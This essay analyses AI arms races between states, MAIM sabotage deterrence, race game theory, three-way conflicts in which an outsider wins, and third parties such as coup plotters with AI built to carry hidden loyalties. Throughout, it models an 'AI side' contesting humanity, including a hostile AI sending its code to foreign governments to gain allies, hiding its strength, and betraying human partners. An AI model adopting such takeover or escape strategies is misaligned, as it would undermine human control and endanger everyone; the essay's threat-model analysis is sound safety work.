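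When the two sides have goodwill toward each other, the outcome can depend on how many weapons they start with. Suppose the grievance is −1, so that each side would disarm if the other had no weapons, but both still respond at 1.2. They disarm completely if they start with less than 5 units each and race without limit if they start with more. An early agreement could therefore work even if the same agreement would fail later.

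The two sides in Richardson's equations don't think ahead, bargain or run out of money, so the equations show where habits of reaction lead rather than what clever opponents would do. The equations also treat all arms alike, whether or not the arms make a surprise attack more tempting.

### How rivalry between states affects the contest with AI

A race between states would leave less time for safety work. *Against racing to AGI*, by the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argues that if racing doubles the speed of AI development, researchers have half as long to study the systems at each level of capability before better ones replace them. Much safety research consists of tests for dangerous behaviour, and these achieve little if competition keeps a developer from stopping when a system fails. Laws and treaties also take time, and racing states have a reason to hide the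 facts that legislators and the public would need.

Racing can also lead leaders to accept more danger. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how scientists on the American atomic bomb project worried that the first test might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million. The paper warns that officials in an AI race might accept a 10% or higher risk of losing control, more than 33,000 times Compton's limit, if the alternative was falling behind a rival.

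An arms race would also speed up the shift in power between humans and AI, which would make preventive war more tempting. Developers trying to win might hand AI research over to AI systems completely. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of a system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year.

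The human side would also be more divided. Rival states have less reason to share safety research or warn each other about a dangerous system. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote a suggestion that a hostile AI could send its code to foreign governments with "little to lose and a lot to gain". An AI side that gained allies this way would need less strength of its own to resist the rest of humanity.

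Richardson's equations show how rivalry among states could leave humans weaker than AI without any visible escalation. Time a state spends on off-switches and monitoring is time lost in its race with other states, so rivalry discourages defences against AI. If this doubles the restraint on the human side in the example where both sides settle at 2 units, humans settle at 0.86 and the AI side at 1.43. Both sides have fewer arms than before, but humans now have fewer than the AI side.

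Finally, a race between states would put more pressure on armed forces to let AI systems make decisions for them, and it is the most likely reason humans would voluntarily hand over control of weapons. Rendall and colleagues think automated nuclear decisions might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" as a precedent.

### Deterring a bid for dominance with sabotage

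Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect states to let a rival win such a race. A rival would endanger everyone if it lost control of a superintelligent system, and could dominate everyone if it kept control. Other states therefore have a reason to stop the project either way, which should discourage anyone from starting it. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and argue that the leading AI powers are already in it.

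States could sabotage a project in increasingly serious ways:

- Spies read the developers' messages and learn what to target.
- Insiders or hackers secretly damage the training data, the model or the chips, so that the finished system disappoints. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this with Stuxnet, the computer worm used against Iran's nuclear programme.
- Hackers openly disable a data centre's cooling or power supply.
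- Missiles or other weapons destroy data centres or power stations.
- States threaten things that have nothing to do with AI.

Under most of these measures, the racing state would lose only its project, so they are a weaker deterrent than nuclear retaliation. Suppose dominance is worth 20 times what the project costs. If a failed bid for dominance loses only the project, sabotage must succeed more than 95% of the time to make the bid a loss on average. If failure also brings a punishment as large as the prize, that threshold falls to about 48%. Threatening other assets would therefore make MAIM a much stronger deterrent, but it would also bring MAIM closer to ordinary war.

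Detection is an obvious difficulty. *Against racing to AGI* points out that better algorithms and chips, and training spread over many sites, will eventually let developers advance without huge data centres. A state might then miss a secret project, or fire missiles at a data centre that it wrongly thought was training a dangerous system. Hendrycks and colleagues think spying is easy now, because one unknown flaw in an office messaging program or a phone would expose most AI companies. They also expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site is breaking the rules, though they admit that such inspectors are speculative. Their answer is convincing for today's giant projects but much less so for small ones, though they don't intend the standoff to last for decades.

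A state might also try to protect its project, but Hendrycks and colleagues say that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground could take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could sabotage it during construction, and insiders and hackers would remain a threat afterwards. Even rumours of an underground site could cause alarm, so Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to build any, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences.

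However, protection against hackers may improve faster than protection against missiles. *Against racing to AGI* suggests that a large project could use many AI systems to fix its own software. It adds that cyberattacks have rarely done severe, targeted damage, even in wars between states with strong hacking skills. If hacking stopped working, the two sides could attack each other only with missiles, and both have nuclear weapons.

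Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states reduce the danger of escalation by explaining in advance how they would respond to a threatening project, building data centres far from cities, and developing better cyberattacks so that they never need missiles. But Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. They think a state might take that risk if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself at great speed. This would make the threat least credible early on, when carrying it out would be safest.

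*Against racing to AGI* leaves open whether MAIM would do more good than harm. Both a standoff and a race could provoke a nuclear war. A standoff would give researchers more time, but it might also encourage states to train AI systems to seek power over their enemies.

Data centres that states left open to each other's sabotage under MAIM would also be easier for humans to shut down if the AI systems inside turned hostile, which would preserve some human leverage. But an AI side might see the preparations for sabotage as the means for a first strike against it.

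### Why a shared catastrophe might not stop a race

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) argues that states might not slow down even if winning the race to AGI could destroy them all. It models two equal states that could each deploy AGI first.

Suppose two states are racing to deploy an AI system that has an 80% chance of being safe, and the first to deploy spends 10 to do so. If the system is safe, that state wins a prize V and the other gets nothing. If it isn't, both are ruined and lose D. Deploying first is worth 0.8V − 0.2D − 10, and coming second is worth −0.2D. The expected loss from ruin is the same in both cases, so deploying first is better whenever V is above 12.5, however large D is.

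If the prize is 100 and ruin costs 1,000, for example, deploying first is worth 80 − 200 − 10 = −130 and coming second is worth −200. Each state races to deploy, although both would be better off if neither did. Tan calls the range of prizes where this happens the "suicide region". It grows with the cost of ruin:

| Cost of ruin to each state | Prize above which a state races | Prize above which it expects a gain | Prize above which the two together expect a gain |
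|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| 1,000 | 12.5 | 262.5 | 512.5 |
| 10,000 | 12.5 | 2,512.5 | 5,012.5 |

In Tan's comparison, nuclear weapons deter because a state that doesn't strike stays at peace. Waiting is then worth 0 instead of −0.2D, where D is the loss from ruin, so the risk of ruin from waiting no longer offsets the risk from striking. With the same numbers, a nuclear first strike would be worthwhile only if the prize were above 262.5 when D is 1,000, and above 2,512.5 when D is 10,000.

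The result depends heavily on the assumption that the rival will deploy if the first state waits. Suppose the rival would deploy only with probability r, an extension not in Tan's paper. In the example with a prize of 100, waiting is then worth −200r, which is better than −130 if r is below 65%. If ruin is valued at −10,000, waiting is better if r is below 96.5%. A worse catastrophe therefore does deter a state that sees any real chance of its rival holding back.

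Tan contrasts his model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at RAND, in which mutual restraint can last if the harm from losing control of AI would outweigh the advantage of being first. He thinks their model applies before states start racing and his applies afterward. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether a race has already started.

Tan's cancellation also requires the risk to be the same whoever deploys. If a state thinks its own system is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 70%, counting ruin as a loss of 1,000 raises the advantage of going first from 70 to 170. So the people who worry most about catastrophe and trust their rivals least have the strongest reason to race. If the state thought its rival's system was 90% likely to be safe, it would do better to let the rival go first.

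The result also depends on the assumption that the winner takes everything. When the loss from ruin is set at 1,000, the suicide region disappears if the loser is guaranteed about 49% of the prize. Tan's other remedy is to make a state or company deposit money that it forfeits if it deploys a system without a safety certificate. To remove the problem completely, the deposit would have to be twice each state's loss from ruin, which Tan admits nobody could pay if that ruin were global. A smaller deposit would still help. Inspections could calm the race while the rival was far behind, but Tan warns that they might make a state rush if it learned that it was about to lose.

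Tan also predicts that smaller disasters won't stop the race, because the prize for winning stays the same. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that a disaster can make a developer stop, but those pauses lasted only days or weeks.

### The arguments for and against racing

The case for racing is strongest if a rival will race regardless of what others do. A country that held back would then face most of the same danger of catastrophe, and would also risk domination by the rival. People who want the United States to race usually assume that AGI could be built soon, that it would give its owner a decisive advantage, and that China would use that advantage to impose lasting authoritarian rule. They also argue that AGI could cure diseases and make people richer, and that researchers need powerful AI systems to learn how to control them.

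Rendall and colleagues discuss an influential version of this case by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He argued in 2024 that a country with a large lead could use part of it to slow down for safety work at the most dangerous moment. It could spend a year on safety and still win if it were two years ahead, but not if it were only one month ahead. The leader could then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength.

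Rendall and colleagues reply that Aschenbrenner's plan would require the United States to reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and then to intimidate China into accepting its terms or disarm it with acceptable losses. American leaders would have to want to use their lead to improve safety, and the Trump administration has shown little interest in that. An American monopoly could also help a dictator take power inside the United States.

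The lead might not last, because a rival with the skill to use the finished model could catch up by stealing it. *Against racing to AGI* notes that AI companies' security generally reaches only level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, where level 5 could keep out the most determined states.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise the dispute with invented payoffs for two states:

| What the states do | Payoffs as supporters of racing see them | Payoffs after the objections |
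|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races alone | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | 1 each |

The payoffs in the middle column form a prisoner's dilemma, so each state does better by racing whatever the other does. The last column reflects the dangers of a race and doubts that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. With its payoffs, racing is as good as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing no longer dominates, which is true only in the sense that racing is no longer better in both cases.

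The case against racing therefore depends on whether a state's choice affects its rival's. Suppose that if a state races, its rival always races too, and that this outcome is worth 1 to the state. Holding back is worth 3 if the rival also holds back and 0 if the rival races, so it is the better choice if the rival has more than a one in three chance of holding back in response. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think states influence their rivals strongly, and that agreements and deterrence can strengthen this influence. They don't say what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless.

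Whether China is racing therefore matters a great deal. Rendall and colleagues find little public evidence that it is. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that people linked to the United States had created almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence. The United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has allowed some exports of advanced chips to China. But public statements are weak evidence about a secret programme, and Rendall and colleagues warn that China might start racing if it came to believe the United States was.

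### Rivalry and restraint in late 2026

In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and to set up a direct channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release.

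Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). China's state news agency gave a more general account, in which Xi called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control.

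The rivalry has continued alongside the talks. On 16 November the United States announced new limits on the chips that Chinese companies can use through data centres in other countries. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States. China threatened countermeasures. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump also rejected global regulation of AI at the Shenzhen summit.

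These agreements address some of the ways rivalry between states could weaken humans against AI. A warning channel could stop one country from mistaking a runaway AI for an attack by the other. Shared tests could help both notice a dangerous system, and a rule against autonomous military action would keep weapons under human control. But Bessent's description of that rule doesn't specify what counts as a major action or how each country would check that the other was complying. The reported agreements also set no limit on how fast either country may develop AI, so they do little to slow the shift in power between humans and AI.

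## How a third side can win when two equals fight

A war between two equals can also leave both under the rule of somebody weaker. This outsider might be a neutral state, a company or another group of AI systems. It can gain because the two equals aim at each other, because each needs its support, because the war exhausts both, or because it provoked the war. The evidence comes from puzzles, mathematical models of combat and a few well-known wars, and none of it involves advanced AI.

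### The three-way duel

Suppose humans, the AI side and an outsider all fire at the same moment, round after round, until at most one is left. Humans and the AI side each hit 80% of the time and aim at each other. The outsider hits 50% of the time and aims at the AI side until either humans or the AI side falls. This duel is an illustration with invented numbers, not a forecast.

In each round the AI side has an 80% chance of hitting humans, while humans and the outsider together have a 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 90% chance of hitting the AI side. Both rivals therefore fall in the same round 72% of the time, only the AI side falls 18% of the time, and only humans fall 8% of the time. In the other 2% neither falls and everyone shoots again. Leaving out the rounds where neither falls, both rivals fall together 0.72/0.98, or about 73%, of the time, and the outsider wins without being shot at. Otherwise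 it has to fight the survivor, and it wins that duel 11% of the time.

The first row of this table gives the result, and the others change one thing at a time:

| Who aims at whom until somebody falls | Outsider wins | Humans win | AI side wins | Nobody survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans and AI at each other, outsider at AI | 76% | 8% | 4% | 12% |
| The same, but the outsider hits only 10% of the time | 69% | 15% | 13% | 3% |
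| Humans and AI at each other, outsider holds its fire | 70% | 7% | 7% | 15% |
| AI at humans, humans at outsider, outsider at AI | 9% | 10% | 38% | 43% |

The outsider's skill hardly matters in the first two rows, because its advantage comes from nobody aiming at it. It loses that advantage in the last row. Humans do slightly better there than in the first row, so they have a reason to turn on the outsider once it starts shooting. They have no such reason while it holds its fire, because attacking it while the AI side kept shooting at them would cut their chance of winning from 7% to 3%. An outsider that waits until one rival has fallen gives up a few percentage points in its chance of winning but is much safer.

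### Holding fire and taking turns

The result depends on the rules. *Truel in the Sun* (2020) summarises a 1997 article in which the game theorists Marc Kilgour and Steven Brams compared many versions of the fight. When the shooters take turns and may not miss on purpose, each does best to fire at the better shot of its two opponents, because a hit leaves only the weaker one to face. Being the best shot is therefore a weakness in many versions.

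The weakest shooter in a three-way duel sometimes does best by missing on purpose. In one of their problems, Arnold hits 30% of the time, Bert always hits and Charlie hits 50% of the time, and they fire in that order. If Arnold hits Charlie, Bert kills Arnold next, so aiming at Charlie gives Arnold a 21% chance of surviving. If he hits Bert, he has to fight Charlie, who shoots first, so aiming at Bert gives him a 28% chance. If he fires into the air, Bert shoots Charlie, who is the greater threat, and Arnold gets one shot at Bert, which gives him a 30% chance. Bert, the best shot, still survives the other 70% of the time.

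Kilgour and Brams also found that peace can last when all players have unlimited bullets and may hold their fire. If they fire in a fixed order, nobody gains by killing an opponent, because the killer becomes the survivor's only target. But they found that pacts are fragile and that small rule changes, such as a limit on the number of rounds, can reverse what a player should do.

*Cooperative vs. Non-Cooperative Truels* (Bossert, Brams and Kilgour, 2000) assumes three equally skilled players who never miss. Each wants first to survive and then to have as few living opponents as possible, and each dislikes one opponent more than the other. If all three fire at once in a single round, a player whom neither of the others dislikes most may survive alone, because it can fire into the air while the other two kill each other. If there is such a player, a long truel in which players take turns always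 ends with it as the only survivor. So an outsider may not need to be weak to benefit, as long as it is nobody's main enemy.

With several rounds of simultaneous fire, though, the only equilibrium outcome in this model is that everyone dies. If the players can talk and make binding agreements, a truce in which all three live becomes stable instead.

The strongest player can also have the best chance of surviving. *Survival of the strongest in a sequential truel* describes an equilibrium where the two better shots hold their fire and leave the weakest to shoot. The weakest must shoot at someone because nobody gets a payoff if the game ends with all three alive. This equilibrium requires the two stronger players to act before the weakest, and the usual one, where they shoot at each other, is still possible. Two strong rivals can therefore avoid fighting each other, but only if each expects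 the other to hold back.

### Selling support to either side

An outsider can also gain by offering help to one of the rivals. The sociologist Georg Simmel called such a party the *tertius gaudens*, the third who rejoices. In *The Number of Members as Determining the Sociological Form of the Group*, he explains that the help only has to tip the balance, so the more equal the rivals are, the less help is needed. This is how a small party in parliament can extract large concessions from two big ones.

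The British engineer Frederick Lanchester's "square law", the standard mathematical model of attrition, gives a rough estimate of the size of this effect. It assumes that each side destroys enemy forces at a rate proportional to its own numbers. When two forces of equal quality fight to the end, the larger is left with the square root of the difference between the squares of their sizes. Two forces of 100 destroy each other completely, but if an ally with a force of 5 joins one of them at the start, that side wins with √(105² − 100²), or about 32, left.

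Grass, Kress and colleagues (2017), in *Lanchester Model for Three-Way Combat*, extended the square law to three sides, each dividing its fire between the other two in fixed proportions. They found that from some starting positions, one side cannot win but can decide which of the others does by choosing where to aim.

Two equals may each prefer to ally with a weaker third side rather than with each other. The sociologist Theodore Caplow gave one explanation in *A Theory of Coalitions in the Triad* (1956). He assumed that each party wants to control as many of the others as possible, that the stronger of two parties can control the weaker, and that allies add their strengths together. Suppose humans and the AI side each have a strength of 3 and the outsider has 2. If humans ally with the outsider, they control it because they are stronger, and the alliance controls the AI side. If they ally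 with the AI side, they control only the outsider, because their partner is their equal. The same is true for the AI side, so both rivals prefer the outsider, which can choose between them.

*On Coalition Formation in Simple Games* (Shenoy, 1978) restates Caplow's theory mathematically, along with William Gamson's theory that allies expect to divide the gains in proportion to what each brings. Gamson's theory makes the same prediction in this case, since humans would expect three fifths of the gains from an alliance with the outsider and half from one with the AI side.

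In Caplow's theory, however, the outsider ends up under its own ally's control. To rule both rivals, it has to finish stronger than its ally, and that depends on when it joins. For example, an outsider of strength 30 might face two rivals of strength 100 each. If it joins one of them at the start, the alliance wins with about 83 left. Even if the ally takes all the losses, it still has about 53 to the outsider's 30. If the outsider waits until the rivals have worn each other down to 20 each, the alliance wins with about 46 left. If the ally takes all the losses this time, the outsider has 30 and the ally about 16.

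An outsider that joins early also has to trust its ally to keep its promises. Humans who promised a neutral company half the world's data centres might refuse to hand them over once the AI side was gone. This commitment problem gives the outsider another reason to wait until its ally is too weak to risk breaking its promises.

### Exhaustion

The square law also shows how much a victory can cost when the enemy is nearly as strong. A winner that starts with a force of 100 has the following left, which is also the size of outsider that could then fight it on equal terms:

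| Strength of the enemy | Winner's remaining force |
|---|---|
| 50 | 87 |
| 80 | 60 |
| 90 | 44 |
| 95 | 31 |
| 99 | 14 |

If the loser was 90% as strong as the winner before the war, an outsider with half the winner's prewar strength could therefore defeat the winner afterward. Real armies usually retreat or surrender long before they lose this much, so the real effect is smaller than the table shows.

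The winner also needs time to recover, and humans and AI might recover at very different speeds. An AI side with spare computers could replace lost copies in hours, but it would need years to replace a chip factory. The outsider has to escape the damage too, since a neutral country would gain little from a war that released a pandemic or ruined harvests everywhere.

*The Attrition Dynamics of Multilateral War* (Kress, Lin and MacKay, 2018) reaches a much bleaker result, in which all three sides are destroyed unless one can beat the other two combined. In its model, each side can switch its fire between enemies at any time, and a side that can't win tries to leave the eventual winner as weak as possible. If one side comes close to dominating, the other two turn their fire on it and stop it.

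This contradicts the idea that weakness is an advantage, but in the model no side can stay out, and each must direct all its fire at someone. When Kress and colleagues changed the goal so that each side cared only about reducing its own losses, the two strongest could settle into fighting each other while leaving the weakest alone. They quote Caplow's observation from sociology that "the triadic situation often favors the weak over the strong".

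Their main example was the Syrian civil war, which they expected to continue towards mutual destruction unless the parties reached an agreement or an outside power such as Russia made one of them dominant. Russia rescued the government for a time, but in December 2024 the government fell within two weeks to a coalition led by the successor of Jabhat al-Nusra, one of the smaller forces they had listed. By then Russia was busy fighting in Ukraine, and Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, the government's other main protector. One case can't refute a model, but this one fits exhaustion better than mutual destruction.

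### Byzantium, Persia and the Arab conquests

The best-known example of exhaustion is the war of 602–628 between the Byzantine empire and Sasanian Persia, the two great powers of western Asia. It began after mutineers killed the Byzantine emperor Maurice, which gave the Persian king Khosrow II a pretext to invade. Persian armies took Antioch and Damascus by 613, Jerusalem in 614 and Alexandria in about 619. In 626 they camped across the strait from Constantinople while their Avar allies besieged it. The emperor Heraclius struck back through the Caucasus with Turkic help and won a decisive battle near Nineveh in December 627. Persian nobles overthrew Khosrow two months later, and the peace restored the old border.

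The war had badly damaged both empires. Byzantium had been without Egypt, its main source of grain and a large part of its revenue, for about ten years. Heraclius had halved official salaries and melted down church silver to pay his troops. Persia went through a plague, a civil war and a rapid succession of rulers before Yazdegerd III took the throne in 632. There is no reliable count of the dead. Chroniclers' figures for the fall of Jerusalem alone range from 17,000 to more than 60,000, although archaeologists have found little sign of destruction on that scale.

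Arab armies from the new Muslim state began attacking both empires in about 633. The state had been founded at Medina only in 622, in the middle of the war, and neither empire seems to have considered it a serious rival. Its armies defeated the main Byzantine army at the Yarmouk river in 636 and took the Persian capital, Ctesiphon, at about the same time. They completed the conquest of Egypt in 642, and Yazdegerd died a fugitive in 651. The Muslim state ended up ruling all of Persia as well as Syria and Egypt, the richest Byzantine provinces. Byzantium survived for another eight centuries.

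The timing strongly suggests that exhaustion mattered. The historian Hugh Kennedy, in *The Great Arab Conquests* (2007), doubts that Muslim armies could have made any progress against the two empires a generation earlier. Other historians give more weight to other causes. Fred Donner, in *The Early Islamic Conquests* (1981), stresses the new state's ability to organise Arabian tribes that had never fought under a single command. Parvaneh Pourshariati, in *Decline and Fall of the Sasanian Empire* (2008), blames the collapse of the alliance between the Persian dynasty and the great Parthian noble families. Around the time the war began, Khosrow had also abolished the Arab client kingdom that guarded his desert frontier.

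Exhaustion probably made the Arab conquests possible but wasn't enough to cause them. People remember these conquests partly because they were unusual, and exhausted rivals don't always fall to an outsider. Iran and Iraq fought from 1980 to 1988, lost hundreds of thousands of people and ended close to where they had started, and no third power took over both.

### Provoking the war

An outsider that expects to gain from a war has a reason to start one. Simmel treats provoking the fight as a separate strategy, divide and rule. In one of his examples, Venice gave high titles to young or minor nobles on the mainland. This enraged the older families, and when the quarrel turned violent, Venice legally confiscated the offenders' estates. Simmel thought the method worked best when the provoker stayed out of sight and the victims were already angry.

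During the Cold War, strategists worried about the nuclear version, which they called catalytic war. Kahn listed it in *On Thermonuclear War* as one of the ways a nuclear war could begin. In a catalytic war, a third country deliberately starts a war between the two great powers for its own reasons. It might, for example, fire a missile from a submarine at an American city, and the United States might blame the Soviet Union.

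The outsider could provoke a strike without fully convincing anyone that an attack was coming. In the earlier example based on Ellsberg's work, a side with a good chance of disarming its enemy would strike if it thought the risk of being attacked was above 11%. Suppose humans put that risk at 2%, and an outsider stages an incident that humans would consider nine times as likely if the AI side were preparing an attack as if it weren't. Their estimate would rise to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.98), or about 16%. They would still think an attack unlikely, but they would strike because the risk was now above 11%.

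The superpowers reduced this danger by building forces that could survive an attack and by communicating directly. They opened a hotline in 1963, and in 1971 they agreed to notify each other of any accidental or unauthorised launch. Humans and an AI side would have no such channel unless they built one. An outsider with its own capable AI could also stage a cyberattack that imitated the AI side's methods.

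Provocation can also backfire. In a secret telegram in January 1917, Germany proposed an alliance to Mexico if the United States entered the First World War, and offered to help it recover Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. Germany wanted to keep American forces busy at home. British codebreakers intercepted the telegram, American newspapers printed it, and Mexico declined the offer. The United States declared war on Germany in April, mainly because of submarine attacks, but the telegram had helped turn the American public against Germany. Some provocations may have succeeded without being discovered, so the historical record is a poor guide to how often provocation works.

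### Whether the two rivals would unite

The main objection is that two equals who see the danger will make peace or join forces against the outsider. Simmel agrees that the outsider loses its advantage once they unite, and they may be able to remove that advantage even without uniting. In his example, British trades fought over which of them should do a given job, and employers played them off against one another to push down wages. If the trades and employers fixed a wage for each kind of work, employers could still choose the workers but could no longer use that choice to lower pay.

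The bargaining model supports the objection. In the earlier example with even odds and 20% of the resources destroyed, war was worth 0.4 to each side. If an outsider also has a 40% chance of taking everything from the winner, war is worth 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 to each, and the bargaining range grows from 0.2 to 0.52. A threatening outsider therefore makes peace easier to agree on, provided both rivals know about it.

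A peace that satisfies all three sides is harder to find once the outsider is a serious contender. Gallop (2016) argues that with more than two players, there is sometimes no agreement that would dissuade all of them from fighting. In a simple example, not his, three sides share one unit of resources, and any two can certainly defeat the third. If war destroys 10%, each pair can get 0.9 by fighting, so a peaceful deal has to give every pair at least 0.9. The three pairs' shares would then have to add up to at least 2.7, but they can add up to only 2, because each side belongs to two pairs. War would have to destroy at least a third of the resources before any deal was safe, whereas with two sides, any destruction leaves room for a deal.

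The other difficulty is that the two sides have to trust each other. In the three-way duel where the outsider holds its fire until somebody falls, humans and the AI side both survive if they both shoot the outsider and then make peace. If they shoot it and then fight each other, each wins only 17% of the time. If humans shoot at the outsider while the AI side shoots at humans, the AI side wins 77% of the time and humans 3%. So even if the AI side were certain that humans would shoot at the outsider, it would do better to betray them unless it was at least 72% sure that the peace would last afterwards. Kress and colleagues find the same weakness in temporary alliances, because whichever partner comes out slightly stronger can destroy the other once their common enemy is gone.

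The two superpowers worked together against a weaker state in 1977. In August the Soviet Union told the United States that its satellites had spotted preparations for a nuclear test in South Africa's Kalahari desert. American satellites confirmed this, and South Africa called off the test after both governments and several others put pressure on it. It helped that the Americans could check the Soviet claim from space, that there were still some weeks to act, and that neither superpower had to weaken its defences against the other. South Africa still went on to build six nuclear weapons in secret, which it dismantled around 1990.

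Athens and Thebes did much worse against Philip II of Macedon, whose kingdom had been close to collapse when he came to power in 359 BCE. From 356 the two cities were on opposite sides of a ten-year war over the shrine at Delphi. Thebes could not win it and called in Philip, who finished the war in 346 and gained a seat on the council that governed the shrine. The Athenian politician Demosthenes had been warning about Philip since 351, but the cities distrusted each other too much to form an alliance until 339. Philip defeated their combined forces at Chaeronea the following year and became the leader of nearly all Greece.

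Humans and an AI side would probably be closer to Athens and Thebes than to the superpowers of 1977. Computing power and skill are harder to see than a test site in a desert, and an AI outsider could hide its strength as Mohseni describes. The balance could also shift within months. Above all, each side would join a pact against the outsider only if it believed the other would not attack once the outsider was gone, and two sides with that much trust might not have been fighting.

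## Who the third side could be, and when its rule would last

The third side that ends up ruling both humans and an AI side could be a small group of people with loyal AI systems, a government or company that keeps its emergency powers, the owner of something both sides need, or another AI. These can overlap, since a government with emergency powers might also control the chip factories. Most of the evidence is scenarios and arguments, which show how a third side might take power but are a poor guide to how likely that is.

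### A small group with loyal AI

A dictator needs soldiers who will shoot, officials who will carry out orders and workers who will turn up, and any of them can refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this limit by doing all those jobs for one person. They think the most likely plotters are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials.

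A head of state might openly insist that military robots put his or her orders first. The head of an AI company might have AI researchers build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of systems, which would pass it on to the generation after. A few people could also keep the most powerful systems to themselves and use them to design weapons or hack the army's robots. They wouldn't need to control the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that could stop other forces from intervening.

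Davidson and colleagues illustrate this with a story set in 2030. The US government puts Nathan Reeves in charge of a central project to build superintelligence. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, and has them build a hidden loyalty to him into every later system. The project is so far ahead that no outside body can detect this loyalty. The armed forces adopt the systems. When the president tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves orders robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

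A contest with an AI side would help such a group. It would push armed forces to adopt autonomous weapons quickly, even if they had been cautious in peacetime. Inspectors looking for systems that favoured the AI side might also miss one that favoured a particular human. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* (2026) argues that Claude Mythos, which Anthropic considered too dangerous to release publicly, already makes some kinds of coup more plausible because plotters would need fewer accomplices to cause targeted disruption.

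Audits for hidden loyalties, better security inside AI companies and monitoring of AI systems would make a coup harder. Davidson and colleagues concede that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to power.

Plotters also have to trust one another. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) tells a story with two endings about OpenBrain, a leading American AI company. In the "slowdown" ending, an Oversight Committee of company executives and government officials controls the most powerful AI, and a few members fantasise about taking over the world. Some hold back because their allies might lose their nerve or the AI might betray them. The AI also reasons in English that staff can read, which makes a secret loyalty hard to keep. The committee lets its members read the logs of one another's conversations with the AI, so nobody can secretly get its help with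 a plot.

Some critics think a human takeover might be less bad than an AI takeover. Davidson and colleagues' post mentions the possibility that it would be only a tenth as bad, although its writer has also argued that it could be worse. One reader replied that if it were only a tenth as bad, a human takeover might be the best available outcome, because it would end the race that makes an AI takeover likely.

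Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI takes over and all the value of the future is lost, so the expected loss is 30%. Now suppose human plotters succeed in 10% of cases, and each success loses a tenth of the future's value. If all these cases would otherwise have ended in an AI takeover, the expected loss falls to 20% + 1% = 21%. If none of them would have, it rises to 30% + 1% = 31%. Human coups therefore reduce the expected loss only if more than one in ten of them prevents an AI takeover.

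Another participant in the discussion of *AI-enabled coups* doubted that such coups would prevent many AI takeovers. Most people would oppose a plotter's plans, so the plotter would have few humans to supervise the AI and would have to trust it. An AI that then seized power and handed it to the plotter was probably trustworthy enough not to have taken over for itself anyway. A hostile AI could also divide humanity by offering power to each of several ambitious people and gaining influence as they took it.

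### Emergency powers that outlast the emergency

A war with AI would give a government good reasons to watch every large computer and take control of AI companies. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the president uses the Defense Production Act, a real law from 1950, to shut down the AI projects of OpenBrain's five closest American rivals. The rivals sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's AI computing from 20% to 50%. Their leaders cooperate because they get positions in the new structure, which is how the Oversight Committee becomes so powerful.

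In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin describes how a temporary surveillance state, set up to prevent an AI takeover, could become permanent. The surveillance might be necessary at first, to stop terrorists or others from using dangerous AI, and then spread to other purposes. Martin points out that weaker surveillance reduces the danger from the state but increases the danger from everyone else. A company could also entrench itself. In one of Martin's stories, a firm called AdvanTech uses its early lead to crush competitors, sway public opinion and escape regulation.

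The end of a war with AI would be hard to recognise. A defeated government can sign a surrender, but an AI side might survive as a copy on a computer that nobody has searched. Even an honest government would struggle to prove that the danger had passed, so a dishonest one could cite that danger indefinitely to justify keeping its powers.

Emergency powers have sometimes lasted for years, but they don't always keep a government in office. The German decree that suspended civil liberties after the Reichstag fire in February 1933 stayed in force until the Nazi regime fell in 1945. Egypt was under a state of emergency from 1981 to 2012. Britain's government took sweeping powers during the Second World War, but voters removed Winston Churchill in July 1945, before the war with Japan ended.

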